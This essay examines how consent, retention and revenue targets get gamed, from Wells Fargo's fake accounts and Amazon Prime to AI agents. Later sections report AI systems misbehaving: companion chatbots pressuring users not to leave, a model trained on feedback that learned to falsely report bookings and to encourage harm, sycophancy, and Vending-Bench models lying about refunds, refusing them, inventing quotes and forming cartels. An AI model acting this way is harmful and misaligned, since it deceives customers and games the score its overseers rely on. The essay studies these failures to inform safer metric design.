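In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured how much the design of an offer affects whether people accept it. In their first experiment, 1,762 American adults answered questions about privacy and then read that the survey company had enrolled them in a data-protection service, which would be free at first and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. They did not know the service was fictitious when they chose whether to accept it.

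| Version | What a person had to do to decline | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | Pass over a "recommended" accept button, reject protection on a second screen, and give a reason | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | Do all of this, wait through screens about identity theft, and answer a confusing final question | 41.9% |

Of every 1,000 people, about 113 accepted on the control page and 419 on the aggressive version. The design therefore produced about 73% of the acceptances on the aggressive version, and no one could tell from a log of clicks which ones they were. Tripling the price made no clear difference, which suggests that many people were not weighing the terms at all.

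Participants with less education were significantly more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated participants. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without provoking the anger that the aggressive version did. A firm that relies on complaints to detect pressure would probably miss it, and an agent that loses credit for complaints has a reason to use it.

A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing increased acceptance the most, while messages urging people to act now did not increase it.

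Nobody in these experiments paid anything, and people may be more careful with their own money. Cookie notices are evidence from ordinary browsing, because European law generally requires websites to get consent before tracking visitors. Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, examined the notices on 680 popular UK websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. They then used a browser extension to show eight designs to 40 people. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, and adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

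*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports field experiments on consent notices with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. Highlighting the "accept" button and ticking boxes in advance both strongly affected what visitors chose. Visitors responded most often when the notice was at the lower left of the screen. If every box started unticked, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would have agreed to tracking by other companies. A website could therefore greatly change its reported consent rate by redesigning the notice, without changing what it did with the data.

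Banning particular designs has a limited effect. *Cookiescanner* (2023) notes that pre-ticked boxes are now unlawful and that Google received a €150 million fine for a notice that put the option to refuse behind an extra click. But *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes a manual inspection that found at least one dark pattern on 297 of 300 news websites.

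A principal can avoid much of this problem by writing the sign-up page, giving it equally prominent yes and no buttons, and denying the agent permission to change it. The agent could still mislead people before they reach the page, or open accounts for them without using it.

### How bank staff passed a funding test

Employees of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, opened accounts without asking customers. The bank gave branch staff daily targets for selling products such as checking accounts and credit cards. In early 2012, a banker with about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one with 13 could earn $800. Managers could see everyone's progress on scorecards updated daily, and some phoned branches several times a day to ask about sales. The bank's independent directors, in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), concluded that this system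 was the root cause of the misconduct. Employees who had cheated usually blamed the pressure to meet targets and seldom mentioned the bonuses.

The bank did have a condition on its count. In 2002 it began tracking funding rates, on the theory that a customer who wants an account will put money in it. Its "Rolling Funding Rate" was the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if their rate was below 85%. Investigators' notes on one case also describe a policy of crediting bankers for a new account only if it received $100.

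Some employees passed the test by moving about $100 from the customer's existing account into the new one. Others deposited their own money and then withdrew it. The condition therefore added almost nothing to the cost of a false unit in the earlier inequality, because the money belonged to the customer or soon returned to the employee. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, calls the transfers between customers' accounts "simulated funding". CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) gives the bank's estimate that 1,534,280 deposit accounts opened between May 2011 and July 2015 may have been unauthorised and funded this way. These are suspected cases, and the number of proven cases is smaller.

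Only about 85,000 of these accounts, or 5.5%, incurred fees, as did about 14,000 of the 565,443 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The other customers had no charge to alert them, so complaints would have been a poor guide to the scale of the problem.

The funding test still gave a useful warning. The funding rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as targets got harder to meet, even though some employees were faking deposits. Regional managers complained about "junk" accounts, but senior managers tolerated them because they feared stricter standards would also reduce good sales. After 2013 the bank eased its targets and paid more attention to misconduct, and the rate rose above 95% by 2016.

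The test worked less well as a threshold for bonuses. The head of the Arizona region told a district manager to keep branches above the guideline of 87.5% of accounts funded, but warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. In effect, the guideline had come to permit up to one empty account in eight.

The bank also surveyed customers, which could have exposed unauthorised accounts. Some employees entered false phone numbers or their own email addresses to stop the bank reaching customers who might give a poor score. One branch manager's instructions led staff to delete at least 192 customers' phone numbers. A survey depends on accurate contact details, so a principal should get them from a source that the agent can't edit, such as the payment company.

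Requiring consent alone would not have solved the bank's problem either. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts, an adult daughter with 18, a husband with 21, a brother with 14 and a father with 4. These relatives may have agreed to all 81 accounts as a favour, but it is very unlikely that they needed so many.

The bank dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for improper sales practices, and the CFPB records $185 million in total penalties from three authorities. In September 2016 the bank announced it would end product sales targets in its branches. The consent order also required an independent consultant to examine whether the bank kept signatures, allowed a grace period before charging fees, and closed accounts in which the customer had done nothing during that period. Activity that the customer starts is better evidence than a deposit, provided the bank's systems record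 who started it, so that a transfer by an employee doesn't count.

### Independent verification by telephone

A firm could ask an outsider to obtain the customer's agreement, as US telephone companies have done for decades. In the 1990s some companies often switched people's long-distance service to themselves without permission, a practice called slamming. According to Mondaq's *FCC Proposes Elimination and Streamlining of Slamming and Truth-in-Billing Rules*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded late in that decade with detailed rules. One permitted method is third-party verification, in which a separate company confirms with the customer that they want to switch. The verifier must have no financial incentive to confirm the switch.

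Dishonest companies found three ways around this. The crudest was to fake the recording. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Plans $9 Million Forfeiture for Fabricated Switching Authorizations* reports that GPSPS, an Atlanta company that was the subject of over 150 complaints, created fake audio of customers agreeing. The FCC proposed a penalty of more than $9 million in 2014. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2014) proposed $7.62 million against Optic Internet Protocol, whose recordings also appeared to be fabricated. The customers said they had had no contact with Optic before it started charging them. Speech-generating software has since made convincing fakes much easier to produce.

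Another method used recordings of the customer's real voice. In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Announces More Massive Fines for Slamming, Cramming* describes how telemarketers for three related Californian companies said they were calling on behalf of the customer's existing provider and asked some questions. The companies then used the recorded answers as authority to switch the service, although the customer had agreed to something else.

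The third way is for a salesperson to lie about the offer, then pass the customer to an honest verifier, who asks whether they want to switch and gets a sincere yes. The FCC (2018) closed this loophole with a rule that a material misrepresentation in the sales call makes the customer's agreement invalid, even if the verification appears proper. If a customer has credible evidence of a misrepresentation, the company has to rebut it. A company that the FCC fines for abusing third-party verification also cannot use it for five years.

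The FCC decided against making companies record their sales calls, because most calls lead to no complaint and storing all of them would be expensive. An AI agent's conversations are already digital, so keeping them should cost much less. A principal could adopt the same rule on disputes, and refuse to count a sign-up that the user credibly contests unless the stored conversation shows that the agent described the offer honestly. The agent must not be able to choose which conversations to store.

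Verification has still failed in some cases. In 2021 the FCC fined Tele Circuit $4.1 million for practices that had harmed elderly and infirm customers, some of whom said the recordings of their agreement were false. In 2025 the FCC proposed replacing its detailed requirements, including third-party verification, with a general duty to use reasonably designed procedures. JSI's *FCC Proposes Modernizing Slamming and Truth-in-Billing Rules* attributes the proposal to changes in the market and the decline of traditional phone lines. A general duty would be a weak condition for an agent's reward, because the agent or its developer would have to decide what is reasonable.

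### When one person agrees and others get the emails

A user's consent does not cover the other people an agent contacts. LinkedIn's Add Connections feature, the subject of the class action over its invitations, let members import their email contacts and invite them to join. If a contact had not joined after a week, LinkedIn sent a reminder in the member's name, and another a week later. LinkedIn argued that members had agreed to this through a series of permission screens.

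Judge Lucy Koh accepted part of that argument in 2014. She ruled that members had consented to the first email but had "plausibly alleged" that they did not consent to the second and third, according to Courthouse News. She let the case proceed without deciding whether the allegation was true. LinkedIn settled in 2015 for $13 million, according to Winston & Strawn's *LinkedIn Agrees to Settle Email Collection Class Action Claims for $13M* (2015).

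The plaintiffs were LinkedIn members who objected to the company's use of their names. The people who received the emails had not agreed to any of them, including the first invitation, but the ruling did not depend on their consent.

Suppose 1,000 members each import 200 different contacts, and 1% of the contacts join. The agent gains 2,000 users, all of whom deliberately opened an account and would pass a consent test. The other 198,000 people receive three emails each, or 594,000 in total, but the count leaves out this burden on them. A stricter test of the 2,000 users' consent would not prevent those emails. The principal would need a separate condition on contact, such as giving an agent no credit for users it emailed without their own permission.

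### Counting silence as agreement

Some sellers of AI agents count a customer's silence as a success. Fin, a customer-support agent associated with the software company Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome" beyond a monthly allowance. Most outcomes are resolutions. Under the definitions on Fin's billing page, a resolution is confirmed when the customer writes something like "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Silence for 24 hours is enough for an assumed resolution.

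This rule has a practical basis, since many satisfied customers close the window without saying thank you. But customers who give up in frustration also close the window, and according to the billing page, Fin charges for this unless it detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Fin does not charge for a request for a human. It also cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The page does not offer this for a customer who phones instead or starts a new conversation.

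If a developer used this definition as a training reward, it would favor guessing over asking clarifying questions. There is a charge when a customer doesn't reply to Fin's answer, but not when the customer doesn't reply to a clarifying question. Suppose that 30% of customers would leave after the agent's first message, whatever it said. An agent that always guessed at an answer would get credit for all of them, while one that first asked what they meant would get none. Nothing on the billing page indicates that anyone trains Fin this way, but a firm that builds its own agent could easily make this mistake.

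Fin also offers a sales service that decides whether a prospect meets the client's criteria. Intercom's *Fin pricing* lists $9.99 for each prospect who qualifies and a lower price for each who does not. The client writes the criteria, but the company that applies them earns more when a prospect qualifies, as affiliate networks did.

A buyer can reduce both problems by asking for separate counts of confirmed and assumed resolutions, and by contacting a sample of the silent customers. The rule should be stricter for sign-ups, where silence should never count as consent. A person who ignores a message that begins "we have opened an account for you" has taken no deliberate action.

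### Signed purchase mandates

Newer payment systems for AI agents, such as AP2, replace the click with a digital signature. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopping agent finds a product, gets a signed description of the purchase from the merchant, and prepares two "mandates", one for the purchase and one for the payment. The user sees them on a "Trusted Surface", such as a confirmation screen on a phone, and signs them. The mandates contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the merchant's description, so if anyone later changes the product or price, the description will no longer match.

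The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. A language model may prepare the mandates, but the Trusted Surface must run on deterministic code, with no language model. A mandate is harder to forge than a log entry because an agent would need the user's signing key or control of the confirmation screen, whereas it could invent a click with only write access to a database. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a related commerce protocol, explains that mandates are evidence of consent that someone may check months later.

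A valid signature still doesn't prove that the user understood the purchase. The shopping agent chooses what to show the user and what to tell them beforehand, so it can lie about a product and then obtain a valid signature. Telephone salespeople did the same when they lied to customers who then confirmed the sale to an honest verifier. Users may also come to approve confirmation screens as automatically as they dismiss cookie notices.

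The evidence is weaker when the user is absent. The user signs an "open" mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. If the limit is "running shoes for up to $150", an unpopular $149 pair would comply. The protocol recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but the agent can still choose badly before then.

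The strength of the proof also depends on who runs each part. AP2 allows one company to play several or all of the roles, and it lets a verifier rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of a credential held by the user. If the firm that profits from the sale also runs the confirmation screen, a signature may prove little more than the firm's own log would. A principal who makes mandates a condition should therefore accept only those that the user signed on a device or service outside the agent's control.

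### Asking the user later

An agent can obtain a click, a deposit, a recording or a signature at the moment of sign-up, when it controls most of what the user sees. It has much less control over what the user tells a stranger two weeks later. The best evidence of consent is therefore probably confirmation from a random sample of users, collected later by someone with no stake in the answer.

The earlier cases suggest how to confirm sign-ups by calling users. The contact details should come from a source the agent can't alter, because bank staff falsified customers' details. The caller should say openly that they are calling for the principal, give the user no reason to prefer answering yes, and treat a lack of response as missing information. The call should also come before the first charge, while the user can still leave without paying and probably remembers signing up.

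Users who don't answer make the result less precise. Suppose the caller tries 200 users, 80 answer, and 60 of those confirm that they agreed. The confirmation rate is 75% among those who answered, but the true share could be anywhere from 30% (if none of the silent users agreed) to 90% (if all of them did). For comparison, the principal can make the same calls to people who joined before the agent started work. If 97% of those who answer confirm, the agent's 75% suggests a problem with its sign-ups. If the earlier figure is also about 75%, the problem probably lies in the product's own sign-up process or in people's memories.

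An agent might respond by coaching users, for example with a welcome email that promises a discount to anyone who says yes when the company calls. Answers to yes-or-no questions are easy to coach, so the caller should ask what the person signed up for and what it will cost. A user who doesn't know about the $10 monthly charge hasn't given informed consent, even if they remember clicking the button. An agent could coach people on those answers too, but it would have to tell them the terms.

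## Does requiring retention show that users are satisfied?

Someone can understand the terms, agree to them and still regret it a month later. A retention test should catch this, because a disappointed user who is free to leave usually leaves. If the test requires activity or payment, it also excludes fake accounts that nobody maintains.

But people also stay with products they don't want. They may not know how to cancel, forget that they are paying, or feel unable to stop. Suppose 100 of a firm's subscribers would cancel this month. Improving the product enough to keep 50 of them could take months, while hiding the cancel link might keep the same 50 and take an afternoon. A target that counts only retained users rewards both equally.

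### Amazon Prime

Prime is Amazon's paid membership, which costs $14.99 a month and offers faster shipping and video streaming. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) quotes the FTC's accusation that Amazon had duped "millions of consumers into unknowingly enrolling". The case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on online charges.

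Customers saw the Prime offer while they were paying for something else. According to LaPresse (2025), the FTC said unclear buttons made it hard to complete a purchase without subscribing. One button for declining read "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

Amazon staff called the Prime cancellation process "Iliad", a reference to the length of Homer's epic, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over ‘deceptive’ Prime program* reports that customers had to click through five pages on a computer or six on a phone to cancel. The FTC alleged that the process was meant to prevent cancellations. It also found internal documents in which staff described the practice of leading customers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

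Amazon had argued that its designs met or exceeded industry standards and were clear to most customers, according to Fortune. It settled in September 2025, days into a jury trial, without admitting wrongdoing and before the jury reached a verdict. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It must also show a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during enrolment, and let people cancel the same way they joined. According to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025), Amazon says it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier.

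The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. The refunds average about $43, roughly the price of three months' membership. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it sued, called the settlement "a drop in the bucket for Amazon", according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*.

Payment records show the same renewed subscription for a member who loves the service and one who tried to cancel but gave up on the fourth page. To tell them apart, a firm has to record attempted cancellations as well as completed ones. It could count anyone who opens the cancellation page as gone unless they then choose to stay when asked one plain question.

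### The law on cancelling

The settlement binds only Amazon. In 2024, the FTC had tried to set a general standard with a "click to cancel" rule, which would have required companies to disclose the main terms, get separate consent to automatic renewal and provide a simple way to cancel, as Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC’s Recently Amended Negative Option Rule* explains. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, six days before it was due to take full effect. The court did so on procedural grounds, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC’s Click-to-Cancel Rule Vacated by Federal Appeals Court* (2025).

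As of December 2026, the US therefore has no general federal rule that cancelling must be as easy as joining. The ruling revived the 1973 version, which covers only prenotification plans, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. In these plans, a seller such as a book club announces the next item and sends it unless the member declines. The FTC restarted the rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for comments, but ZwillGen, in *FTC Reopens Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), expects a new rule to take years.

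The FTC can still sue under the 2010 law, which requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. In October 2026 it joined two states in suing a contact lens retailer, partly over inadequate information about how to cancel automatic refills, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*. Some states, including California and Colorado, have their own cancellation laws. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required the cancellation process to mirror the sign-up process. The city estimates that this could save residents up to $162.5 million a year, according to Williams (2026) in *Why 'Click-To-Cancel' Rules Are Popping Up Across The US*.

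The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also provides for reminders before renewal payments, although its subscription provisions take effect later than the rest of the Act. EU rules that apply from June 2026 require an online withdrawal button, but only during the withdrawal period for a new contract, which is usually 14 days. The UK reminders address a problem that easy cancellation doesn't solve, because customers who have forgotten they are paying won't think to cancel.

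### Forgotten subscriptions

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated how much sellers earn from people who don't get round to cancelling. They used payment card replacements as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the question under study. A subscription normally continues if the customer does nothing, but when a card expires or goes missing, it usually ends unless the customer gives the service the new card's details.

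The researchers used records from a large US card network to study ten services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions whose owners got a new card 6, 12 or 18 months after signing up. A service lost about 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month, but about 8% a month in the two months around a card replacement.

Purchases of groceries and fuel on the same accounts soon returned almost exactly to their earlier level, so people had not generally switched cards, though some may have moved their subscriptions to another card.

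Einav and colleagues built two models to estimate how the extra cancellations affect revenue. In the first, subscribers decide whether to stay only in months when they happen to think about it, estimated at 18% of months on average across services. At that rate, a person who stops wanting a service has about a 30% chance of still paying after six monthly opportunities to cancel.

In this model, subscribers' inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, compared with what services would earn if subscribers decided every month whether to stay. The increase ranged from 14% for one service to 230% for another, whose subscribers stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9. At a service with an 87% increase, about 47 cents of every dollar of revenue comes from people who would have left if they had been making that decision every month.

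In the other model, subscribers always pay attention but find it a nuisance to cancel or renew, and the average increase is 120%. The data can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably more important, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

Both figures may be too high. The models assume that people who leave never return, but about 20% of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the study. The models also hold prices and the number of initial subscribers fixed, though some people may avoid automatic renewal because they expect to forget. In *Discussion*, a response to the paper, Strulov-Shlain infers that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers, but finds it unclear how bad this is. Someone who doesn't bother to enter a new card number may still have liked the service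 a little.

Requiring subscribers to make an active choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the other model. An agent with a retention target would gain by avoiding such choices, and could do so by stopping renewal notices or turning on automatic card updates. Automatic updates would be convenient for satisfied customers, but would also remove one of the few occasions on which dissatisfied customers decide whether to stay.

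### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Dissatisfied subscribers who forget to cancel don't have to keep using the product. But companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, can prolong use itself when people are trying to stop. Most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In each of 200 tests per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell and classified the reply. Across five apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. The rates were 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth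 app, Flourish, never used it. Flourish focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter.

The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then gave each person one of six replies at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with a slightly different neutral reply, and rated their intention to stop using such an app from 0 to 100.

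| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

People stayed longest when the companion hinted at something unsaid. They were curious, but in a further experiment, people who got such a hint did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral reply. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after one of the five pressuring replies, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. A target that counts messages would credit the agent for those attempts to leave.

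Measuring retention over a longer period might discourage the cruder tactics, since people who read the pleading or the refusal were much more inclined to quit. It would probably not discourage the hint, which kept people longest and did not significantly change their intention to quit. The experiments show that pressure can increase use without increasing enjoyment, but they were short, and the ratings concern a fictional app. Researchers would have to follow real users for months to show dependence.

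### Training on users' approval

De Freitas and colleagues did not establish how the apps came to reply this way. A developer could write such replies deliberately, or a model could learn them from users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether this kind of learning produces manipulation. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

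In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support them in doing something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Before training, the model responded safely in nearly all these conversations, but it learned to encourage the harm within a few rounds of training.

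The researchers then made most of the therapy users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. An average satisfaction score would hardly reveal this. A random sample of 60 users has about a 30% chance of including none of the 2%, and any it does include may well say they are happy with the chatbot.

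Two attempts to prevent the manipulation had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment used simulated users, so it is an imperfect guide to real products. The researchers had a language model describe the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which probably made them easier to identify than real people would be. In El and Zou's sales experiment, training on simulated customers' choices increased false product claims, which suggests that the general problem extends beyond therapy and booking.

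Later theoretical work explains when training on a reward makes a behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study sycophancy, which they define as affirming what a user believes even when it is wrong. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The change in how often a behaviour occurs is

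Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Here g is 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and Z is the average of e^(βr). Both the covariance and the average are calculated for the model before training.

Suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers, and e^(βr) is 2 for those answers and 1 for answers that correct the user. The covariance is 0.16 and Z is 1.2, so training raises the rate of agreement by about 13 percentage points, to 33%. If the model never agreed with false claims before training, the rate would stay at zero.

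The formula applies to any behaviour and any reward, so r could also be a prediction of whether the user will return tomorrow. Training on that prediction would make flattery more common if flattering answers tended to receive higher predictions than honest ones. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This could work for sycophancy, but a developer has to identify a harmful behaviour before penalising it.

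### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the influence of the reward that had limited sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account as an example of giving short-term preferences too much weight.

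Usage measures played a less direct part in that account. OpenAI said that its A/B tests before release compare models on ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. The tests of this update looked favourable, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The account attributes the change in training to ratings and doesn't specify how much usage counted in the decision to release. The episode is therefore good evidence that rewarding approval can produce flattery, but weaker evidence about rewarding retention. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users thought the sycophancy was deliberately meant to keep them engaged, but their suspicion doesn't establish the company's motive.

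### A stricter definition

A principal could count users as retained only if they are still there after a clear reminder, could have left as easily as they joined, and say they are content when asked later. The table shows which of these conditions would exclude the users in the cases above.

| User | Reminder | Easy exit | Later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime member who never meant to join | Yes, if they read it | Only once they notice the charge | Yes |
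| Prime member who gave up cancelling | No, they already know | Yes | Yes |
| Subscriber who forgot | Yes, if they read it | No | Yes |
| Person whom a companion app keeps talking | No | Only if a goodbye ends the chat | Perhaps not |
| Traveller with a false booking confirmation | No | No | Yes, after the travel date |
| Person whom a chatbot flatters | No | No | Probably not |

The agent should not write or send the reminder, because it could make the price hard to notice among news about the product. The reminder should state the charge and include a link that cancels in one step. Even then, many people won't open it, so staying after a reminder is weak evidence of satisfaction.

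An experiment can show how much inaction affects retention. Suppose a principal sends reminders to two random groups of 1,000 subscribers each. People in the first group keep their subscriptions unless they click to leave, and 850 stay. People in the second lose theirs unless they click to stay, and 550 stay. The 850 include people who no longer want the service but ignored the reminder, and the 550 exclude satisfied people who ignored it. If inaction is the only thing distorting the results, between 55% and 85% of subscribers want to stay. The principal can use a small sample to limit how many satisfied customers lose their subscriptions.

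The later question can also go to a sample of users. People may say yes to "Are you happy with the service?" out of politeness, so it would be better to ask whether they would sign up again today at the same price. The question should come after the consequences appear, because a traveller who wrongly believes that a flight is booked will be content until they reach the airport.

The definition works well for obstruction and forgetting, because obstructed users want to leave and forgetful ones would want to if they remembered. It is much weaker for flattery and dependence, because the person may want to stay and say so sincerely. For a chatbot that gives advice, the principal should also have someone outside the growth team read a sample of conversations and check whether the advice was sound. The sample should include extra conversations with people who seem isolated or distressed, because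 a random sample could easily miss a small group that the agent treats differently.

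## What happens when revenue is counted after refunds?

A growth target can count money instead of people, so the principal doesn't have to judge what a user feels. But gross revenue includes a sale as soon as a customer places an order, even though the firm may never receive the money or may have to refund it.

The Chiu brothers, mentioned earlier, placed about 4,000 orders worth about $23.7 million with Nordstrom, a US department store chain, knowing it would cancel them. Nordstrom still paid about $1.4 million in commissions and rebates on the cancelled orders, or roughly $350 per order, according to the US Justice Department. About $650,000 of this reached the brothers as cashback. An order takes a few minutes to place, and the buyer pays nothing if it is cancelled. If Nordstrom had paid commissions and rebates only on goods it shipped and did not take back, these orders would have earned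 nothing.

Companies can also inflate revenue through sales to real buyers. In channel stuffing, a manufacturer ships distributors more than they can sell, usually just before the end of a quarter, and books the shipments as revenue. Distributors may agree because they get a discount, extra time to pay or the right to return the goods. In 2004 the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to pay $150 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had improperly booked $1.5 billion of revenue from excessive sales to its two largest wholesalers.

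Suppose a distributor normally buys 1,000 units a month, and a manufacturer persuades it to buy 3,000 in March. If the distributor returns the extra 2,000 in April, counting sales after returns removes the gain. If it keeps them and orders nothing in April and May, there are no returns to subtract. Only a longer measuring period then shows that the sales came early.

### A score that rewards withholding refunds

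Counting only the cash a firm has kept would have made the Nordstrom orders worthless, but it also gives an agent a reason not to pay refunds. Agents have withheld refunds in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the simulation to test whether models could stay coherent over a long task. Every model had runs that went wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

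Agents got much better at the task, and Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, made it harder in *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be judged only on this balance and should do "whatever it takes" to maximise it.

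A bank balance used as a score is already net of refunds, because it falls whenever the agent pays one. But if the agent ignores a request for a $3 refund it owes, its score stays $3 higher than if it had paid.

Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another, but each has its own score. The table combines findings from the solo and Arena versions.

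| Model | Refunds | Suppliers and rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to customers about refunds | Lied to suppliers and organised a price cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Paid none of hundreds of requests | Invented quotes from other suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid every request | Quoted real prices but joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No lies about refunds found | Fixed prices, less often than earlier models |
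| Claude Fable 5 | Reasoned that it could skip a payment | Lied to a supplier and proposed cartels |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in six Arena games | Invented supplier bids and took part in cartels in all six games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 in six Arena games | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused refunds | Lied to suppliers but rejected collusion |
| Grok 4.7 | Refused most refunds | Lied to suppliers and rivals |

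Opus 4.6 offered one customer a $3.50 refund and then reconsidered, according to Inc. In a year-end note quoted by Claude World, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving "hundreds of dollars". The model finished with $8,018.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 was clearly more honest than Opus 4.7 but earned much less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless "membership". These losses had little to do with refunds, but a firm choosing between the two models by bank balance would have kept Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds. Opus 4.8 also seemed to decline unethical actions to avoid the consequences, so it might behave worse where it expected no punishment.

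### How much does refusing refunds earn?

Opus 5 averaged a balance of $11,182 when it ran a vending machine alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* wrongly describes this as the result of a year of competition. In the Arena round of July 2026, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to TechFeed.

If both models' customers had similar complaints, Opus 5 saved about $650 over six games by withholding refunds. That is a little over $100 a game, or about 1.5% of its Arena balance. GPT-5.6 Sol won despite paying refunds, and GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena while paying every refund request. Refusing refunds was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for winning.

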